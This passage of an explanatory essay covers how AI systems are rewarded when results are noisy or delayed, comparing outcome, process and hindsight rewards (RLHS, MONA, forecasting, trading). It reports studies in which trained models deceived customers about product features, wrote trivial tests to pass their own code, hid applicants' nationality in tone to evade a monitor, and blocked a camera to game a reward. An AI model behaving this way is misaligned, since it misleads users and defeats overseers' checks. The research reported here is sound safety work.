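| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss rewards sound and unsound attempts equally often, so the average advantage of each is zero and the model should only change at random. Shao and colleagues traced the improvement to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how much one update can change the model. Clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. This model often wrote Python code to help it think, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of answers right when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model.

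Other researchers think the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a model from another family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that on new problems only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offer an explanation that doesn't require the model to have seen the problems, and Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled.

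Random rewards seldom helped models from other families, and Shao and colleagues write in a 2026 revision of their paper that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Researchers who test a new reward are also judging a decision by its result. A gain of 25 points on this model is weak evidence for the reward, because random rewards would have produced most of it. They can get better evidence by testing the reward on other models and new problems, and by comparing its gains with those from random rewards.

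### How often do models reach right answers badly?

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models guessed, searched for or recalled an answer instead of deriving it. The rate rose from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many subjects. Depending on the model, such shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked right.

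Their figures for one model, GPT-5.5, can be used to estimate the two success rates in the running example. The model was right in 48.1% of its attempts and took shortcuts in 22%. It was right without a shortcut in 38.0%. So attempts without shortcuts succeeded about 49% of the time (38.0/78), and attempts with them about 46% (10.1/22). A right answer raises the probability that the model avoided a shortcut only from 78% to 79%. In training, rates like these would give attempts without shortcuts an average advantage of 0.006 before division by the standard deviation, compared with 0.09 in the example.

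GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, but these figures combine many problems. If the model takes shortcuts mostly on the hardest problems, shortcuts may reach the correct answer more often than honest derivations do on those problems, and training would then encourage them. The figures are also uncertain because the detector agreed with human experts only 75% of the time and missed 39% of the shortcuts they found.

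Some of these shortcuts also seem sound. In one of Ren and colleagues' main examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, then tested nearby numbers until it found six that gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem called for a derivation from number theory. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so the check proves the answer. The solution isn't evidence that the model can do the derivation, but that doesn't make it badly reasoned.

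A memorised answer is a clearer fault. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe solutions that contain invalid steps and then suddenly state the right result. When they made the model answer these problems with no reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems where its reasoning had gone wrong in other ways. They also gave leading models 32 problems that their own small model had only got right through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with faulty reasoning, and the weaker o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with faulty reasoning.

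Better models may therefore have less of this problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) likewise found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks in the largest and best models.

Checkers also mark good work wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts reviewed 152 apparent mistakes on three sets of physics problems and attributed only four to the model and the rest to faulty questions or grading. When a checker rejects right answers, both α and β fall. If it rejected a quarter of all right answers at random, the success rates in the running example would be 0.6 and 0.375. Training would still favour sound reasoning, but less strongly.

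### Rewarding the steps after all

Researchers have returned to process rewards for problems where a right answer isn't enough. Mang and colleagues trained a second model to mark each solution against a list of points specific to the problem, and used its marks as the reward. This reduced sudden unexplained answers by 71% compared with outcome rewards. The trained model could solve 62.6% of AIME problems with valid reasoning within 1,024 attempts, up from 26.7%. For another 21% of the problems, it could still reach the right answer only through faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a similar change at DeepSeek, which had popularised outcome rewards. Its developers trained one model to find faults in mathematical proofs and another to check whether those faults were real, then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing its own mistakes.

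A computer accepts a proof in a formal language such as Lean only if every step is valid, so α is 1, β is 0 and the outcome reward is also a process reward. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the problem somebody wanted to solve.

A model that marks reasoning steps can be fooled by good presentation. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 43% of the improvement in a model's process reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses, so a large part of the gain had come from style. In another study, a small model trained on step marks alone fell from 71% to 31% on school maths problems. The researchers avoided this drop by rewarding right answers as usual and using the step marks only when every attempt in a group had failed. In that case the model can't learn from the outcome reward, because all the attempts score zero.

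## How should AI systems be rewarded when results are noisy, late or hard to judge?

When someone asks an AI system whether to change suppliers, there is no answer key to grade the advice against, the consequences may take months to appear, and a sensible change can still go badly.

Developers who train a system to give such advice have to decide when raters should judge it. A rater who judges it at once rewards whatever looks good to her, which may include false reassurance, while one who waits for the result rewards good luck along with good judgement. Training on human ratings mostly relies on immediate judgements. *Position* (2026), a paper about chatbots and well-being, argues that such ratings favour replies that soothe or agree with the user, while developers rarely measure how the user fares later.

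### Feedback after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to show raters the consequences without waiting for them. They trained a small language model as a shopping assistant that could see the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer couldn't see the features, so he had to ask about the one he needed, such as 8K resolution in a television, and then buy one product or none.

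A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A larger model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. It did this immediately in one version, and in the other only after a simulation showed whether the purchase had met the customer's need.

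| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' rating (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Customers' actual score | −0.71 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they wanted. In one conversation, the assistant trained on immediate feedback said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained on simulated outcomes correctly told the customer that no television in the shop had 8K resolution.

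A rater who judges immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, so the assistant can earn a better rating by raising the rater's hopes. It can't influence a simulated outcome this way if the developers keep the conversation out of the simulator. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate either. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own, weaker model, customers still scored 0.12 on average.

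They then ran a study with 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, people liked the two kinds of assistant about equally (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). Once they knew what they had bought, their ratings were 2.65 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 3.71 for the other. Regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively.

This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when a system can mislead its rater. It is much weaker evidence that hindsight helps when the outcome depends on luck, because the assistant could look up whether a television has 8K resolution. An example of luck would be a supplier who was reliable for ten years going bankrupt a week after the system recommends him.

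For slow consequences, Liang and colleagues prove that a simulation can stop early. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N steps changes the comparison between two ways of advising by at most:

(largest possible difference in one step's reward) × γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the fraction is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the bound covers only the steps left out, not errors in the simulated ones, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may miss long chains of cause and effect.

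### Approval before the consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recommend nearly the opposite in *MONA*. They are concerned about *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to take an innocent-looking step now because it makes cheating possible later.

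MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the system to maximise only this, one step at a time:

reward for a step = immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. Later results don't affect the reward, so the system gains nothing from a step whose advantages the overseer can't foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it had never seen. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

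In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. With MONA, its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

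The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so the agent could get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the DeepMind team's published data that agents did this 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after training with MONA.

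Under MONA, the overseer will also reject good ideas that they don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. AlphaGo would probably not have learned that move from an overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, and proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

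The results also depend on where the overseer's forecasts come from. In the camera experiment, the program calculated them exactly. When Heath used a trained model's predictions instead, the best version still never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact forecasts. His training runs were very short, so longer training might close much of the gap.

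### Whose hidden information matters?

Farquhar and colleagues discuss *RLHS* and warn against hindsight feedback. In the loan setting, they tried basing approval on outcomes, approving a summary if a fixed copy of the model made the right decision from it. The model went back to conveying nationality through tone, even though it was still trained to optimize only one step ahead.

Each team is right about its own example. In the shop, the assistant has information about what the television can do that the customer lacks, and the outcome reveals it. In the loan setting, the important information is the overseer's knowledge that nationality shouldn't affect the decision. The model can't learn this rule from the measured outcome, because decisions that break it score better.

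So neither method would solve the other's problem. An overseer who believes the assistant's claim about the television will approve of that claim, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't prevent flattery or deception within a single step. Hindsight wouldn't help with the loans, because discriminatory decisions would still look accurate afterwards.

A developer could use outcomes to check factual claims and foresight to approve steps that might affect a later measurement. This combination follows from the two sets of experiments, but neither team tested it. Farquhar and colleagues describe intermediate kinds of approval, in which an overseer could predict a step's value herself, ask a prediction market, complete the task in a simulator, or let the agent complete the task in a simulator. They expect safety to decline as approval depends more on what the agent achieves.

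### Four questions about the reward

The disagreement between the two teams suggests two questions for a developer, and Bayes' rule suggests two more:

- Does the system know more than the evaluator?
- Can the system influence the measured result?
- How strongly does a result separate sound choices from unsound ones?
- How many comparable results are there?

If the system knows more than its evaluators, they should see at least a simulated outcome before rating it. Liang and colleagues tested this advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, and it worked in all three. Prat's model, in which experts choose whatever makes them look able, gives another reason to follow it. Applying that model to AI systems is inference, though, since a language model in training has no career to protect. If the evaluator knows as much as the system and can assess what she knows, the outcome adds nothing,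 and she should judge the choice itself.

If the system can influence the measured result, developers should not use that result to reward any step that could affect it. The MONA experiments support this advice, but only in small settings built to make cheating possible. A less drastic solution is to give someone else control of the measurement, for example by having another person write the tests for the system's code. This second suggestion is an inference from theory. It agrees with the revised informativeness principle, under which an agent's control over a measure is a reason to leave that measure out of the agent's contract.

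Results make a poor reward when they barely separate sound choices from unsound ones, even if they are measured honestly. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 attempts by AI systems to answer 30 questions from a prediction market. The systems picked the right side about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it did not.

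They therefore trained a forecasting model without using results. A second model graded its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes. They measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score in which always answering 50% scores 0.25. On one set of 229 questions, the score improved from 0.192 to 0.151. On another set of 126, it improved from 0.162 to 0.147, while the market's prices scored 0.134.

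Marks for reasoning can improve forecasts, but Chai and colleagues didn't train a comparable model on results, so they can't show that marks work better. Marks also don't always help. When the researchers skipped the preliminary training and gave one mark for a whole attempt instead of one for each stage, the accuracy of one version of the model fell from 69.8% before training to 65.1% afterwards.

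Whether a forecast picked the right side is also a crude measure of its quality, because an overconfident forecaster can be right as often as a careful one. Results can therefore be more informative than Chai and colleagues suggest if the reward depends on the stated probability.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a reward of this kind to train a model on 5,120 questions about real events. They showed the model only news from before each event and rewarded it solely for the probability it had given to what happened. On 293 questions that people had written for a forecasting site, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and the gap between its stated probabilities and how often events occurred fell from about 22 percentage points to 10. This is close to the ideal case for rewarding results, because the model couldn't influence the events and there were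 thousands of them. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that handles delayed results by storing predictions, adding the rewards when the events have happened, and then training on them.

The number of results a developer needs depends on how informative each one is. Suppose she starts at even odds on whether a system reasons soundly and wants to reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Let p be the success rate of sound systems and q that of unsound ones. If the system is in fact sound and its results are independent, she will need roughly:

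ln(19) / [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

If q is 50%, about 15 results are needed when p is 80%, and about 590 when p is 55%. A developer of forecasting systems can collect 590 results, but a company that asks for advice on one merger can't.

When there are few results, a simulator can supply more. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, had 16 leading models run the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. Customers who received incomplete deliveries ordered less several weeks later. Only three models earned more on average than a simple fixed rule. Bansal and colleagues could restart the simulation from any morning with a different order. When they replayed cases in which a model had noted that it should buy more but hadn't, adding the extra order raised the value of the business by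 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

Replaying the same morning gives both choices the same luck, which removes much of the noise from the comparison. It doesn't show which choice was better given what was known beforehand, since a reckless order may happen to do well that morning. To find that out, the developer should repeat the comparison with different luck. She should also be careful with quick substitutes for the final result. When Bansal and colleagues trained a model on a daily measure of how well it restocked individual products, the daily scores rose but the 90-day results got worse.

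An AI system can also overreact to one result without being trained on it, because many agents write notes about past tasks and read them before the next one. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested 11 models on 256 invented tasks. Each task offered two tools, one of which had clearly been more reliable over hundreds of runs. When the previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance, models that read their own lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note.

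This is close to resulting, but part of it may be reasonable. A recent failure could be a sign that the tool had broken, unless the records specified that failures were independent, and the effect was much smaller when they did. When Nakayashiki then told the models to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known before the outcome, the rate fell to 7.5%. A different instruction, which was the same after success and failure and let the model write that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

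### Combining a review with a result

Many projects fall between these cases because their results are informative but noisy, and a reviewer can partly assess the reasoning. Bayes' rule gives a way to use both the result and the reviewer's assessment.

Suppose an AI system advises companies on where to put their warehouses, and 70% of its recommendations are sound. A reviewer who doesn't know the results gives a high mark to 75% of the sound recommendations and 30% of the unsound ones. A high mark therefore has a likelihood ratio of 75/30, or 2.5, and a low mark has one of 25/70, or 0.36. As with the chief executive's dismissals, sound recommendations succeed 80% of the time and unsound ones 50%, so the ratios are 1.6 for a success and 0.4 for a failure. For a recommendation with a high mark that failed:

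0.70/0.30 × 2.5 × 0.4 = 2.33

The good review and the bad result cancel exactly, and the probability that the recommendation was sound stays at 70%. The other combinations work in the same way:

| Mark | Result | Product of the two ratios | Probability that it was sound | Logarithm of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Success | 4.0 | 90% | 1.39 |
| High | Failure | 1.0 | 70% | 0 |
| Low | Success | 0.57 | 57% | −0.56 |
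| Low | Failure | 0.14 | 25% | −1.95 |

A developer could use the last column as the reward. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so the reward would be a weighted sum of the mark and the result. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes maths training that used such sums and gave the steps weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Bayes' rule suggests choosing the weights by how well each signal separates sound work from unsound, though this is an inference from theory. The weights would need regular revision, because a system trained on the marks will learn what impresses the reviewer. If unsound recommendations came to earn high marks 70% of the time, the ratio for a high mark would fall from 2.5 to about 1.07.

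Multiplying the raw scores instead of the likelihood ratios can reward bad reasoning. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, trained a model to pick shares and had another model score its reasoning from 0 to 1. If the reward is the return times this score, a 4% loss gives a reward of −3.6 when the score is 0.9 and −0.8 when it is 0.2, so the model does better by reasoning badly whenever it predicts a loss. When they tested this rule, the reasoning scores averaged 0.71 on profitable choices and 0.58 on losing ones.

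They fixed this by treating gains and losses differently. With r for the return and s for the reasoning score:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) after a gain, and r × (2 − s) after a loss

The reward for the same loss is now −4.4 with good reasoning and −7.2 with bad. But the rule seems to let a model that explains itself well gain by picking more volatile shares. If a share is equally likely to gain or lose 10%, the average reward for picking it is 10 × (s − 0.75), where s is the reasoning score, so the average is positive when s is above 0.75. This weakness follows from the formula, but Sun and colleagues don't report a test of it.

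The researchers trained the model on Chinese shares and tested it on later months. Training on returns alone reduced its reasoning score from 0.90 to 0.44, while the combined reward raised it to 0.97. Returns were almost the same under both rewards (37.6% and 37.8%). The rise to 0.97 is unsurprising because the combined reward included the reasoning score. The fall to 0.44 is better evidence, and suggests that rewarding noisy results alone can make reasoning worse. On American shares, the combined reward produced a return of 15.3%, compared with 12.6% for training on returns alone. But the untrained model earned 16.9%, and results in the four-month test varied so much between training runs that they are weak evidence about which method invests better.

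Multiplying the likelihood ratios in the warehouse example also assumes that the mark and the result are independent once we know whether the recommendation was sound. This assumption fails if the reviewer hears about the result before giving her mark, because the result can then influence it. Suppose that, after a failure, she gives low marks to 50% of the sound recommendations and 90% of the unsound ones. Her low mark then has a likelihood ratio of 50/90, or 0.56. A developer who still uses 0.36 counts part of the failure twice, and puts the probability that the recommendation was sound at 25% instead of 34%.

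The same can happen without a biased reviewer. A polished presentation may earn a high mark and also persuade the company to give the project a larger budget, which makes success more likely even if the recommendation was unsound. The success should then count for less than 1.6.

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts separately for accuracy, evidence and reasoning, which helps developers find out why a forecast failed. But the reasoning score compares the forecast with an account of events written after the outcome was known, so a developer who added this score to the accuracy score would count some evidence twice.

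Developers can avoid this and still learn from results by using them to calibrate the reviewer. Chai and colleagues prove that marks for each stage of a task can replace the final reward, reducing noise without changing the average direction of training, if each mark equals the change in the expected final reward at that stage. For example, a search that raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.7 should earn 0.1. Their own marks don't meet this condition by design, since they measure general qualities such as the reliability of sources.

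*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a judge's written instructions until the judge's verdicts fit the true outcomes of a small set of tasks. The method then freezes the instructions and applies them to other tasks, where the judge doesn't see the outcome. If a developer later learns how one of those tasks turned out, she can still count the result as new evidence, because it didn't affect the judge's verdict.
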